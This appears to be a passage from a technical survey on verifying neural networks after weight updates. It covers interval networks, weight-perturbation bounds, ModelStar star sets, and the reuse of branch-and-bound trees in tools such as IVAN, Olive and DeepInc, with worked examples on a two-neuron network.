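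The random 100×100 layers show why this effect should happen. Interval widening occurs four more times after a range on the first of five layers, but not after a range on the last. The two-neuron network is too shallow for this effect. Its gap between the interval bound and the true maximum is 2 before any change, 2 + δ if the last layer can change, and 2 − 2δ if the first layer can.

Evans and Tanner derived the smallest change to one layer that produces a chosen output for a given input. They work backward from the output to find how far the layer's pre-activations must move. For a single input, dividing that distance by the length of the layer's input gives the size of the change. The method requires the later layers to be invertible near that point, so they tested it with leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero. The test network had five layers and sorted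 points in a plane into four classes.

| Layer | Smallest change that flips the label (Frobenius norm) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 |
| 2 | 0.198 |
| 3 | 0.151 |
| 4 | 0.104 |
| 5 | 0.105 |

The last two layers needed only a quarter as much change as the first. Evans and Tanner then retrained one layer at a time to flip the label, with a penalty on changing the weights. Retraining any one layer flipped the label when the penalty was light, but only layers 4 and 5 worked when it was heavier.

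They found a similar trend in Phi-2, a small language model, where layers near the end, such as layer 30, were more sensitive than early ones. To test this, they replaced the later layers with a linear approximation around the current weights, so the result measures sensitivity but is not a certificate.

Their ten-layer linear network showed a different pattern. The first layer again needed the largest change, and the second needed a much smaller one. The required change then rose gradually with depth before falling again at the last layer, so across most of the network, earlier layers were more sensitive. Evans and Tanner attribute the rise to the required output change lining up more and more with directions that the surrounding layers transmit weakly. They attribute the pattern at the two ends to the different dimensions of the first and last layers.

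These results are consistent with Wei and Liu, who measured movement in a different network. The Phi-2 result doesn't show which layers move most during language model fine-tuning, because a layer can be very sensitive and hardly move. Evans and Tanner's results for the middle layers differ between networks, so it would be unwise to assume a general rule about depth. However, movement is easy to measure for a particular training run.

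The choice of norm also affects the comparison between layers. In the two-neuron network, the true limit on each weight's change is four times as large for the last layer as for the first. In the Frobenius norm, the smallest harmful change is only twice as large for the last layer (1.5) as for the first (0.75). A layer with many weights looks more fragile under a limit on each weight, because all of them can move at once.

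Evans and Tanner also let several layers of the ten-layer network change together, starting from the first. When more layers could change, a smaller total change was enough to flip the label. The two-neuron network's tolerance fell to 0.107 for the same reason. Testing each layer separately therefore overstates how much change a network can tolerate when all its layers change.

### When a late layer matters more

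The formula shows when the balance tips toward the end of the network. A late layer has more influence if the values entering it are large, or if the layers after an early change shrink it. In the two-neuron network, we can bring this about without altering the function at all. Multiply the first layer's weights and biases by 4 and divide the output weights by 4:

f(x) = 0.5·ReLU(4x + 4) + 0.5·ReLU(4 − 4x)

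The output is still 4 for every x in [−1, 1], and the two-branch proof still gives a bound of 6, but the hidden values are now four times as large and the output weights are a quarter as large. The bound becomes 6 + 1.5δ if the first layer can move by δ, and 6 + 12δ if the last layer can. The first layer therefore tolerates changes of 2/3, while the last layer tolerates only 1/12.

Neither layer is therefore more important in any absolute sense, since two networks that compute the same function can differ in which layer is more sensitive. In both versions of the network, either layer can tolerate a change of one sixth of its original values. Relative change is the natural measure for quantization, where the rounding error scales with the range of a layer's weights. Plain gradient descent takes absolute steps, and rescaling changes their size too. Here it makes the first layer's gradients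 four times smaller and the last layer's four times larger, so the last layer becomes more sensitive and also moves further.

ReLUs can also keep changes in early layers from reaching the output. If a hidden neuron is off for every input in the set, changes to its incoming weights don't affect the output until they switch the neuron on for one of those inputs. The last layer usually has no ReLU after it, so a change to a weight on an active feature reaches the output in full. If an update changes only the last layer, the terms for all the other layers are zero, however sensitive those layers are.

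### Tighter certified bounds

Much of the looseness comes from measuring each later layer separately and then multiplying the measurements. In *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020) instead combined the later layers first and measured the result. They were interested in attackers who tamper with a few stored weights, and in quantization, where they used the certified limits to guide the rounding.

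Their basic method takes a single input and lets one layer's weights change. The layers before it stay the same, so its input is a known vector. From that layer on, the method applies linear relaxation to each unstable ReLU. It then works back from the output, multiplying the later weights and the slopes of the bounding lines into a single row of coefficients, one for each neuron in the changed layer. If every weight in the layer can move by up to ε, the upper bound on the output contains the term

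ε × (sum of the coefficients' absolute values) × (sum of the layer inputs' absolute values)

These are the same three factors as before, except that positive and negative paths through the later layers can cancel before the method takes absolute values. A binary search then finds the largest ε for which the correct class is certain to keep the highest score.

For the two-neuron network at x = 0.5, with the first layer free to move, the coefficients are 2 and 2, and the layer's inputs are 0.5 and, for the bias, 1. The output therefore rises by at most 4 × 1.5 × ε = 6ε from its true value of 4, reaching the limit of 7 at ε = 1/2. This bound is exact, but only for that input. At x = 1, moving the same weights by more than 3/8 can violate the specification. Certifying test images one at a time therefore does not establish what the updated network does on the inputs between them.

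When more than one layer changes, the changes multiply one another, so Weng and colleagues had to rely partly on interval arithmetic. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) likewise begins with one layer at a time and bounds the change in one class's lead over another. The last layer is easy to bound because no activation function follows it. If each of its weights changes by at most ε, each class's score changes by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the layer's inputs, and the lead changes by at most twice that.

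ModelStar, a component of the verification tool NNV3, has since given much tighter results. It represents a set of possible values as a center plus a linear combination of direction vectors, with linear constraints on the coefficients. Each changing weight adds its own direction, so the set preserves dependencies that intervals would lose. If only one layer changes and the input is a single point, the set is exact after that layer's linear step, though later ReLUs can add over-approximation. Each weight can have its own range, whereas the method of Weng and colleagues needs a common limit for each row. Separate ranges are useful for online updates, in which some weights move much more than others.

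Tumlin and colleagues tested ModelStar on a digit classifier with five hidden layers, changing one layer at a time. In one test, they let the fourth layer's weights move by up to 0.2% of the layer's weight range, which is about the error from rounding to 8 bits. ModelStar proved that 69 of 100 test images kept their labels. A baseline they call Certificated-Robust, apparently the method of Weng and colleagues, proved this for 13. The results for the remaining images were inconclusive.

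The improvement takes more computation. Every changing weight adds to the dimension of the set, and ModelStar has to solve linear programs over that set at the later ReLUs. Wide layers and simultaneous changes in several layers slow it down considerably. It therefore suits quantizing a single layer better than online adaptation, where every layer changes at every step.

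## Verifying a whole range of weights at once

A proof can allow for weight changes in advance, whereas bounding the effect of each change on the output uses up the margin of a proof made for one set of weights. An interval network gives every weight and bias a range instead of a single value, and the verifier proves the specification for every network within those ranges. An update that stays within the ranges needs no new proof.

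Prabhakar and Afzal (2020) introduced interval networks in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* to make a fixed network smaller. They merged neurons and used ranges to account for the weights that the merged connections replaced. Wei and Liu instead kept every neuron and used the ranges to allow for future updates.

### Building the interval network

The verifier pushes ranges through the network as before, except that the weights are now ranges too. To multiply the range [a, b] by the range [c, d], it computes the four products ac, ad, bc and bd and keeps the smallest and largest. It adds two ranges by adding their lower ends and their upper ends, and applies the ReLU to both ends.

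Suppose each weight and bias of the two-neuron network can move by up to 0.1, except the output bias, which stays at 0. The specification is still that the output is at most 7. On the branch where x lies in [0, 1], the calculation is:

first neuron: [0.9, 1.1]·[0, 1] + [0.9, 1.1] = [0.9, 2.2]  
second neuron: [−1.1, −0.9]·[0, 1] + [0.9, 1.1] = [−0.2, 1.1], which the ReLU turns into [0, 1.1]  
output: [1.9, 2.1]·[0.9, 2.2] + [1.9, 2.1]·[0, 1.1] = [1.71, 6.93]

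The other branch gives the same result by symmetry. Since 6.93 is below 7, this proves that the specification holds for every network whose six adjustable numbers are each within 0.1 of their original values.

According to Wei and Liu, bounding an interval network takes no longer than bounding an ordinary one, but the bounds are looser. If a weight is w ± δ and the value entering it is c ± r, their product can differ from wc by as much as

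|w|r + δ|c| + δr

The first term is present even when the weights are fixed, and the other two come from the weight range. In a layer with 100 inputs of size about 1, a range of ±0.0025 on each weight widens the bounds on every pre-activation by about 0.25 on each side, and the next layer starts from these wider bounds.

### Checking each update

After each update, a program compares every weight and bias with its range. If all are inside, the verifier has already proved the new network safe. In the two-neuron network, an update that moves the output weights to 2.08 and 1.97 passes. If one of them reaches 2.12, the proof no longer applies. The network may well still be safe, but the verifier has to build new ranges around the current weights to find out.

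The method's soundness depends on this comparison, so a bad estimate of the step size affects only speed and precision. Ranges that are too narrow need rebuilding more often, and ranges that are too wide loosen the bounds.

A rebuild can also fail even if the first build succeeded. Suppose both output weights have drifted to 2.1 while the first layer has not changed. New ranges of ±0.1 give an output bound of 7.26, which is too high. The verifier can narrow the ranges to about ±0.07, or it can use four branches, which reduces the bound to 6.27. Meanwhile, the system can keep running the last network that passed.

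### Wei and Liu's experiments

Wei and Liu's main test in 2021 used a network that predicts human motion. It takes three successive velocities and predicts the next three, so it has nine inputs and nine outputs. It has four layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. In the input set, no velocity component exceeds 1 in size or changes by more than 0.1 between time steps. The specification requires every component of the predicted velocities to stay below 5 in size. It also requires successive predictions to differ by less than 10, which follows from the first requirement.

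The weights changed at each of 100 time steps, and the verifier used 250 branches. The ranges allowed for five steps of the maximum size in either direction. A second test used an image classifier and let each input pixel vary by up to 2/256.

| Method | Motion: time per step | Motion: coverage rate | Images: time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify from scratch | 11.55 s | 93.70% | 74.8 s |
| Reuse the branches | 3.90 s | 93.67% | 24.3 s |
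| Reuse the branches and add an interval network | 0.43 s | 93.14% | 7.8 s |

Reusing the branches avoids most of the splitting, and the interval network avoids most of the remaining bounding. The verifier has very little to compute while the weights stay inside their ranges, so an average of 0.43 s suggests that it rebuilt the motion network's ranges about once every nine steps. The ranges were only guaranteed to last five steps, so the weights probably moved by less than the maximum most of the time.

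The gain was smaller for images. Ranges of this width need rebuilding at most once every six steps, so the average time per step should fall to about 4 s if building a range takes as long as bounding the old branches. The measured average was nearly twice that, so either the builds took longer or the verifier spent several seconds per step on other work.

The 27-fold speed-up was measured against a 2021 verifier that split the input set and bounded each piece. Modern GPU verifiers would probably take much less than 11.55 s to verify a network this small from scratch, so the speed-up over them may be smaller.

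### Coverage rate and the width of the ranges

The coverage rate is the share of the input set, by volume, that lies in branches the verifier has proved. Wei and Liu estimate it by drawing random inputs from the set and counting how many fall in a proved branch. They use it to measure over-approximation, assuming that the specification holds everywhere and that loose bounds explain any shortfall.

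The specification has to hold for every input, so 93% coverage does not prove it. Even verification from scratch left about 6% of the motion network's input set unproved, so the experiment compares the speed of partial proofs. A partial proof can still be useful if the system relies on the network only when the current input lies in a proved branch. In a separate test by Wei and Liu, coverage without weight ranges rose from 70% with 400 branches to 90% with 500 and 100% with 600. For the image classifier, Wei and Liu report times but not how much of the input set the verifier proved.

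Wider ranges stay valid for longer as the weights change, but they reduce coverage. In the two-neuron network with four equal branches, the verifier proves the specification on all four if the weights can move by up to 0.196. Between 0.196 and 0.246, it succeeds only on the two middle branches, so coverage is 50%. Beyond 0.246, it succeeds on none. With hundreds of branches, coverage falls more gradually.

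Ranges that allow k steps of maximum size need rebuilding at most once every k + 1 steps. This reduces the work to at most 17% of that needed to compute new bounds at every step for k = 5, 9% for k = 10 and 5% for k = 20. Most of the saving comes from the first few steps allowed, while coverage keeps falling as the ranges widen.

Wei and Liu plotted time and coverage for ranges of up to 20 maximum steps. At about five steps, the time had already dropped a lot and the loss of coverage was barely noticeable. They found the same with 400, 500 and 600 branches.

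A range of five maximum steps won't suit every network, however. In the motion network, it came to only ±0.0025 on each weight. If the steps were ten times as large, the same rule would give ±0.025, and the bounds might be too loose to prove much. When Wei and Liu multiplied the weight changes by factors of up to five, the speed-up from the interval network shrank. The width of the layers had little effect on the speed-up.

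### Having the next proof ready in time

A step takes 0.43 s on average, but a step with a rebuild still takes about 3.9 s. The verifier can avoid that delay by building the next ranges in the background while the old ones are still valid.

Suppose a build takes T seconds to produce a proof, and its ranges last D seconds. Both are counted from the start of the build, because the verifier centers the ranges on the weights at that moment. If D is less than T, the weights may leave the ranges and the proof may expire before it is finished. Running more builds in parallel does not help.

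If D is greater than T, each proof is usable for D − T seconds. To avoid a gap, a new build has to start at least every D − T seconds. Each build takes T seconds, so the number running at the same time is

T / (D − T), rounded up

If the ranges last twice as long as a build takes, one build at a time is enough. If they last 1.5 times as long, two builds have to run at once, and if they last 1.1 times as long, ten have to.

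Wei and Liu's paper prints a different formula, (D − T)/Δt, where Δt is the time between updates. That can't be right, because it implies that slower builds need fewer processes. In the similar case of a changing input set, they argue that k processes can start a build every T/k seconds. Requiring T/k to be at most D − T gives the formula above.

For the motion network, T is about 3.9 s. With one update per second, ranges of five maximum steps last at least 5 s, so four builds have to run at once. With ten updates per second, the same ranges last only 0.5 s. To outlast a build, ranges would have to allow more than 39 maximum steps, almost twice the widest that Wei and Liu tried.

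Making each build faster would be better. The branches are independent, so 16 processors could divide them up and, in the ideal case, finish in about a quarter of a second. Running one build at a time would then be just enough. Using the 16 processors for 16 separate builds would not help, because each would still take 3.9 s.

Besides an enforced limit on step size, the condition requires every build to succeed and the first proof to be finished before adaptation begins.

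### Linear bounds when the weights vary

A tighter enclosure allows wider ranges, which increases D, but it usually increases T too. Linear relaxation is the natural candidate, but its bounds are linear functions of the input alone. If the weights are also unknown, the first layer contains products of a weight and an input, the second contains products of two weights and an input, and the number of terms grows exponentially with depth.

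*Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (Meyer, 2023) extended a method of this kind to networks whose inputs, weights and biases are all given as ranges. In tests on random networks with 20 neurons per layer, the method quickly became impractical as layers were added. Two layers took 368 seconds. Three layers crashed a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory because the calculation needed a matrix of up to 215 gigabytes.

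Meyer's main method, mixed monotonicity, avoids these expressions by treating every weight and bias as an extra input and bounding the output's derivative with respect to each one. If a derivative is never negative, the output is highest when that weight is at the top of its range, so the method only has to evaluate the network there. If the derivative can change sign, the method uses the more likely end of the range and adds an error term large enough to cover a wrong choice. It repeats this for every run of consecutive layers ending at the current one and intersects the resulting ranges.

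On the two-layer networks, mixed monotonicity took 0.25 s and gave output ranges about a quarter narrower than the linear method's. But its running time grows with the cube of both the width and the depth. A four-layer network with 100 neurons per layer took 225 s for a single input set. At that rate, 250 branches would take more than 15 hours, whereas Wei and Liu's verifier bounded each branch in about 16 milliseconds. The comparison is rough because Meyer's networks had 100 inputs instead of nine and ran on different hardware, but those differences are far too small to explain the gap.

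Meyer doesn't compare the method with plain interval arithmetic, so it is unknown how much more precision Wei and Liu would gain from using it. The test ranges were also random intervals within [−1, 1], hundreds of times wider than the ranges needed to cover a few gradient steps.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope is the set of points formed by adding direction vectors to a center point, with each vector multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. Two neurons that depend on the same uncertain quantity share a coefficient, so the set preserves the connection between them. A polynomial zonotope also allows coefficients to multiply one another, so it can represent the product of two uncertain quantities exactly, which an ordinary zonotope can't.

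*Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues, 2026) applied this to networks built as analog circuits, whose weights vary with small differences in manufacturing. The verifier took 1.2 to 9.5 seconds per input on four small networks, while simulating 1,000 random variations of the largest circuit took almost a day. In one example from a flower-classification task, the verifier proved the label with polynomial zonotopes but not with ordinary zonotopes.

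These times don't apply to online learning. In the circuit model, all the weights are functions of three shared parameters, so the zonotope needs few coefficients to describe them. A gradient step can move thousands of weights independently, and each would need its own coefficient. The method might suit a network that adapts only a few shared numbers, such as one scaling factor per layer.

Wide variations were hard to verify even with three parameters. A convolutional digit classifier got 93 of 100 test images right with its intended weights. The verifier could guarantee the correct result for 64 of them when the parameters varied by up to two standard deviations, and for 28 when they varied by up to three. The guarantee also depends on the fitted circuit model, whose computed sets contained about 98% to 99.5% of the simulated outputs.

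### Star sets

*ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) uses star sets, which resemble zonotopes but allow any linear constraints on the coefficients. The paper shows how the size of the set depends on which layers change.

In a fully connected layer, each weight feeds into only one neuron. For a single input, the directions added by the changing weights can therefore be merged into one per neuron without loss, so a layer with 802,816 weights and 1,024 neurons needs only 1,024 directions. The resulting set is a box, the same one that interval arithmetic would give. ModelStar's advantage comes from later layers, where it tracks how neurons depend on one another.

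When a second layer's weights also change, its uncertain weights multiply uncertain inputs. If the incoming set has m directions and the layer has q weight ranges, there can be m × q products. The same problem arises when the network's input is a set instead of a single point. ModelStar replaces these products with one direction per neuron, which keeps the set manageable but adds over-approximation.

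Zubair and colleagues tested a digit classifier with five hidden layers on 200 images. When every weight in the first layer could move by 0.03% of the layer's weight range, ModelStar proved that 189 images kept their labels. The older linear bounds of Weng and colleagues proved this for 52. When the third and fourth layers varied together, ModelStar verified all 200 images at some range widths where the older method verified none.

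The permitted changes are small. In a layer whose weights run from −0.5 to 0.5, 0.03% of the range is 0.0003, which is less than the largest single step in Wei and Liu's motion network. In a convolutional layer, each weight affects many neurons, so merging the directions loses precision. For one digit classifier, the change ModelStar could tolerate on all 20 test images fell from 0.2% in the second layer to about 0.05% in the third, where the merging began.

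Verification time rises steeply in large layers. The first fully connected layer of VGG19, a large image classifier, has 103 million weights. With weight changes of 0.01%, ModelStar proved the labels of 15 out of 20 images, compared with 8 for the older bounds. With changes of 1%, it took an average of two hours per image on a 64-core machine.

ModelStar's published tests also cover less than Wei and Liu's, because they check individual inputs. On an ACAS Xu network, Zubair and colleagues replaced the input ranges in each safety property with their midpoints. The results therefore show how far the weights can change with the properties still holding at those points, but don't prove the properties over the full ranges. In NNV's documentation, *Weight Perturbation Verification (ModelStar)* lists verification across multiple inputs as not yet supported.

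According to the documentation, ModelStar can use an interval network's weight ranges directly. The check after each update would stay the same, so an engineer could build a quick proof with intervals and then try ModelStar on the cases that remain unproved. Using ModelStar is worthwhile only if the weights stay within their ranges until its slower proof finishes.

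## Reusing the case splits of an earlier proof

When an update moves the weights outside the ranges of an interval network, or nobody prepared such ranges, the verifier has to prove the specification again. It can still reuse the cases into which the earlier proof divided the problem, after any change to the weights. Finding a good division is a large part of the work.

### Why the splits survive a weight change

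Branch and bound builds a tree whose root is the whole problem. Each split gives a node two children, one for each state of the chosen neuron. Each child also inherits every assumption on the path from the root. The proof is complete when the bound at every leaf, or node without children, satisfies the specification. A tree with k leaves has 2k − 1 nodes, so building it takes 2k − 1 bound computations.

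The leaves cover every input, whatever the weights are. At each split, the neuron's pre-activation for a given input is either negative or non-negative, so the input goes to exactly one child and ends up in exactly one leaf. Ugare and colleagues prove this by induction on the number of splits. The argument uses only the network's architecture, so a weight change can move an input to a different leaf but can't leave it uncovered.

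Take the two-neuron network after its first bias has dropped to 0.8:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x + 0.8) + 2·ReLU(1 − x), for x in [−1, 1]

Suppose a verifier splits on the first neuron. In the leaf where it is on, x is at least −0.8 and the output is exactly 3.6. In the leaf where it is off, the output is 2(1 − x), which is at most 4. If another update lowers the bias to 0.7, the border between the leaves moves to −0.7, and an input such as −0.75 moves from the first leaf to the second. The two leaves still cover [−1, 1], but the old bounds no longer apply, so the verifier has to recompute both and gets 3.4 and 4.

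Splits of the input set are simpler still, because they don't depend on the weights. Wei and Liu's verifier reuses these splits after each update, bounding each branch from the earlier proof with the new weights. This cut the time per step to about a third.

Reuse skips the nodes above the leaves, so it needs k bound computations instead of 2k − 1, a saving of less than half. Wei and Liu's larger gain probably includes the time their verifier saved by not choosing where to split. To save much more, a method has to reduce the number of leaves.

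### IVAN: reuse, reordering and pruning

Ugare and colleagues built a tool called IVAN that reuses the case splits of an earlier proof. It stores the old proof as a "specification tree", which records every split and the bound at every node. Their small example has two inputs, four hidden neurons and a specification that the output is at least −14. Verifying the original network takes a tree of nine nodes, five of them leaves. Verifying an updated network from scratch produces the same tree, so it also takes nine bound computations, one per node.

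With plain reuse, IVAN starts by bounding only the five old leaves, and here all five succeed. If a leaf fails, IVAN splits it further, so the method stays complete.

Reordering starts from scratch but uses the old proof to choose better splits. A verifier's heuristic for picking neurons often misjudges how much a split will help, whereas the old tree shows how much each split really helped. IVAN measures this as the rise in the bound at whichever child improved less, because the proof needs both children to succeed. It averages the rise over all the nodes where the verifier split on that neuron, then combines it with the heuristic:

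new score = α × heuristic score + (1 − α) × (average rise − θ)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight IVAN gives the heuristic. IVAN lowers the score of splits that raised the bound by less than the threshold θ on average. In the example, the neuron split first was the least useful. Moving it to the end of the order reduces the tree to five nodes, so verifying with the new order also takes five bound computations.

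The two ideas are hard to combine directly, because starting from the old leaves keeps all the old splits, including the bad ones. IVAN therefore prunes the tree first. Wherever a split raised the bound by no more than θ, IVAN removes the split, keeps one of the two subtrees below it, and attaches that subtree to the parent. It keeps the subtree of the child whose bound was closer to the parent's, on the assumption that the splits that worked for that child will probably work for the parent too.

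Deleting half of a proof still leaves a tree of splits, so its leaves cover every input. The remaining leaves are larger because each has lost an assumption. If one is too large to prove, IVAN splits it again. In the example, pruning removes the split at the root. The pruned tree has three leaves, and the verifier proves all three without further splitting. The full method therefore needs three bound computations instead of nine.

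Pruning matters even more when a network changes repeatedly. Under plain reuse, the tree can only grow from one update to the next, because the verifier splits leaves that fail and never merges them.

### How much IVAN saves

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on local robustness properties of five image classifiers whose weights they had rounded to 16 or 8 bits. The table gives the total time from scratch divided by the total time with IVAN, over the problems that the original verifier solved within the time limit.

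| Network | Neurons | 16 bits, reuse only | 16 bits, full method | 8 bits, reuse only | 8 bits, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, fully connected | 512 | 2.51 | 4.43 | 1.07 | 2.02 |
| MNIST digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 1.62 | 3.09 | 1.27 | 1.71 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 4,852 | 1.02 | 2.52 | 1.08 | 1.78 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 6,244 | 1.43 | 1.87 | 0.75 | 1.53 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 6,756 | 1.64 | 3.21 | 1.15 | 1.25 |

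Rounding to 16 bits changes the weights less than rounding to 8 bits, and the full method gave a larger speed-up at 16 bits for every network. Reordering alone beat reuse alone in nine of the ten tests. The paper's headline speed-up for these classifiers is a geometric mean of 2.4×. The ten full-method figures in the table have a geometric mean of about 2.2×, so the 2.4× is probably an average over individual problems.

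The gain comes almost entirely from a few hard problems. For the fully connected network at 16 bits, 86 easy problems took 19.1 seconds from scratch and 18.1 with IVAN. The 12 harder problems, whose old trees had more than five nodes, took 160 seconds from scratch and 23 with IVAN. The largest speed-up, 43×, was on a problem that went from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, because pruning reduced its 345-node tree to one with 14 leaves to bound.

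On the ACAS Xu networks, where the verifier splits inputs instead of neurons, the mean speed-up was 3.8×. These problems need many splits, with an average of 285 nodes per tree after 16-bit rounding, so there is more to reuse. Measured by total time, the speed-up was 9.5× at 16 bits and 3.1× at 8 bits.

Larger weight changes can make reusing the old tree slower than starting over. Ugare and colleagues also changed every weight at random by 2%, 5% or 10%. At 2%, IVAN was between 1.3 and 2 times as fast as starting over. At 10%, it was slower on four of the five networks, and on one it took almost twice as long, because the old splits no longer suited the new network. A verifier that reuses trees should therefore track how much the weights have changed since the tree was built, and discard the tree when the change is too large.

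They did not test fine-tuned networks or sequences of gradient steps. They argue that even the 2% test changes a network more overall than fine-tuning usually does, which is encouraging for small updates. But a gradient step is chosen to change the output, so it might affect the tree differently from random noise of the same size. The verifier they compared against solved linear programs on a CPU. Running time would be distributed differently in a GPU verifier that bounds many leaves at once, so the speed-ups might not carry over.

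### How small a change leaves the tree the same

For changes to the last layer alone, Ugare and colleagues prove how far the weights can move before the old tree might stop working. Let δ be the Frobenius norm of the change. The old leaves are certain to prove the specification for the new network if

δ ≤ margin / (‖c‖·η)

where the margin is the smallest over all the leaves, and η is the length of the longest vector that could enter the last layer, according to the verifier's enclosures. The vector c holds the coefficients of the outputs in the specification. To require that one class outscore another, for example, c has entries 1 and −1 and length √2.

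In the original two-neuron network, with the inputs split at x = 0, the margin is 1 and c is the number 1. The largest values the hidden neurons can take together in one branch are 2 and 1, so η is √5. The old split therefore works for any change to the output weights with a Frobenius norm of at most 1/√5, or about 0.447.

A search from scratch builds the same tree if, in addition, every smaller tree that failed before fails again. Without a split, the bound for the two-neuron network is 8, which is 1 above the limit of 7. Both hidden values can then be 2, so η is √8, and any change below 1/√8, or about 0.354, leaves the unsplit bound above 7. For changes that small, the new tree is guaranteed to match the old one, and reuse needs two bound computations instead of the three needed to search from scratch.

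If the change is between 0.354 and 0.447, the old split still works but may be unnecessary. Ugare and colleagues have no such guarantee for changes in earlier layers or for the pruned tree, so the evidence for those cases is experimental.

### Searching for counterexamples first

IVAN bounds the old leaves without regard to which are most likely to fail. This wastes time if the update has broken the specification, since one counterexample is enough to prove that it has. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Olive, a tool that starts with the leaves that seem most likely to fail.

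Olive ranks the nodes of the old tree by depth and by their old bounds. A deep node has more neurons fixed, which reduces over-approximation and makes an apparent counterexample more likely to be real. A low bound means the old network was already close to violating the specification there. In a small example on the project's website, *Network and specification*, IVAN goes through three leaves before it finds a counterexample, while Olive starts with the leaf that had the lowest bound and finds it immediately.

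This greedy order could be misleading if the new network differs a lot from the old one, so Olive has a second version that sometimes tries less suspicious nodes.

Zhang and colleagues pruned and quantized five networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 to produce 15 altered ones, which gave 1,445 verification problems. Olive clearly outperformed IVAN on problems with counterexamples, but only matched it when the specification held. This is expected because a proof has to cover every leaf, so the order does not change the total. Olive is therefore most useful where updates often break the specification and the system needs to reject them quickly.

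Some of Olive's advantage may have little to do with the earlier proof. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes a related tool, Oliva, that uses the same kind of ranking on a single network with no old tree. On 690 problems, Oliva was up to 25 times faster than existing verifiers for MNIST and up to 80 times faster for CIFAR-10, again with the largest gains where counterexamples existed. A fair test of reuse would compare Olive with a verifier that already searches in a good order.

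### Replaying old contradictions

Some verifiers treat verification as constraint solving. They write the network as a set of linear equations and ReLU relations, add the condition that the output violates the specification, and look for values that satisfy all of these constraints. If no such values exist, the specification holds. The search still splits on neurons, but each finished leaf ends in a contradiction, usually a single equation whose two sides cannot be equal.

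*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2023) presents DeepInc, a tool built on the verifier Marabou that uses these contradictions. For each finished leaf, DeepInc keeps the neuron assumptions, which variables the equations were solved for, and the equation that produced the contradiction. After the weights change, it makes the same assumptions, solves the new equations for the same variables, and checks whether the corresponding equation is still contradictory.

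For the two-neuron network on the branch [0, 1], the equation is

output = 2 × (first neuron) + 2 × (second neuron)

A violation needs an output above 7, but the neurons are at most 2 and 1, so the right side is at most 6. If both output weights rise to 2.1, the right side is at most 6.3 and the contradiction still holds. If they rise to 2.4, the bound becomes 7.2 and the simple check can no longer rule out a violation, although the true output is only 4.8.

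To avoid such failures, DeepInc first uses linear programming to tighten the bounds on the variables in the equation. Here a linear program would take into account that the two neurons always add up to 2, which restores the contradiction. If the old run ended in a counterexample, DeepInc searches the leaf where it was found, and that leaf's neighbors, for a new one.

Yang and colleagues report that DeepInc was faster than starting over in most cases. In some cases where the property held both before and after the change, it was faster by several orders of magnitude. In their abstract, they take this as evidence that DeepInc is good at finding counterexamples, which is puzzling because a property that holds has no counterexamples. Where DeepInc was slower, they found signs that a small modification had substantially changed the network's behavior and made it harder to verify.

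General-purpose commercial solvers can start from the solution of a similar earlier problem, but when Ugare and colleagues tried this with the solver Gurobi, the speed-up was insignificant.

### Why learned conflicts do not carry over

Solvers for logical formulas get much of their speed from recording conflicts, which are combinations of choices they have proved impossible. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) applies this to neural networks. When its verifier proves that no input can violate the specification at a leaf, it records the neuron states fixed at that leaf as a conflict. Later searches skip any node that contains the whole combination. If a node contains all but one of the states in a conflict, the verifier only has to check the opposite state of the remaining neuron, which avoids a split.

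The method works on a series of related questions about one network. Elsaleh and colleagues prove that a conflict remains valid if the new question has the same network and its sets of inputs and forbidden outputs lie inside those of the old question. This is because any input that broke the conflict in the new question would also have broken it in the old one.

In one test, they searched for the largest ε at which a digit classifier was still robust, and reusing conflicts reduced the average time from 316 to 234 seconds. In another, on a controller for docking spacecraft, the verifier repeatedly split the input set and passed conflicts down to the pieces. The average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) similarly reuses branches across many questions about one unchanged network, to find which input features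 determine a prediction.

The network must stay the same because a conflict recorded for the old weights may no longer hold for the new ones. In the network f(x) = 2·ReLU(x + 0.8) + 2·ReLU(1 − x), the output is at most 4 whenever the first neuron is off, so a verifier checking the limit of 7 could record "first neuron off" as a conflict. Suppose an update raises the second output weight from 2 to 3.6. At x = −1, the first neuron is off and the output is 7.2, which violates the specification, but while the first neuron is on, the output never exceeds 6.48. A verifier that reused the old conflict would skip the only leaf with counterexamples, prove the other one and wrongly report that the specification holds.

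An old split can't cause this error, because it only determines how to divide the problem, and the verifier bounds every resulting leaf again. Reusing a conflict replaces that bound with an old result. The verifier could recheck each conflict under the new weights, but that takes about as much work as bounding the leaf it came from. Yang and colleagues also rejected reusing learned clauses, because a weight update can slightly alter every constraint, while the classical methods assume most constraints stay exactly the same.

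### When a tiny change makes verification hard

None of these methods can guarantee a fast answer, even for a very small update. To see why, suppose g is any network for which it is hard to verify that the output is at most 0. If we replace the weights and bias of its last layer with zeros, the new network outputs 0 for every input, so it is easy to prove that it meets the specification.

Now suppose an update sets the last layer to ε times its original weights and bias, where ε > 0 can be as small as we like. The output becomes ε·g(x), which is at most 0 exactly when g(x) is. Verifying the updated network is therefore as hard as verifying g, and the one-line proof doesn't help. A method that could check every such update in polynomial time could also verify every ReLU network in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP. Restricting updates to the last layer doesn't make the problem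 easier, since this update changes only that layer.

The construction depends on a margin of zero. If the specification were "output ≤ 1", the zero network would have a margin of 1, and a crude upper bound on g from interval arithmetic would prove the update safe for every sufficiently small ε. The margin matters similarly in the theorem of Ugare and colleagues, where the permitted change δ is proportional to the margin and shrinks to zero with it.

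### Random noise does not remove the difficulty

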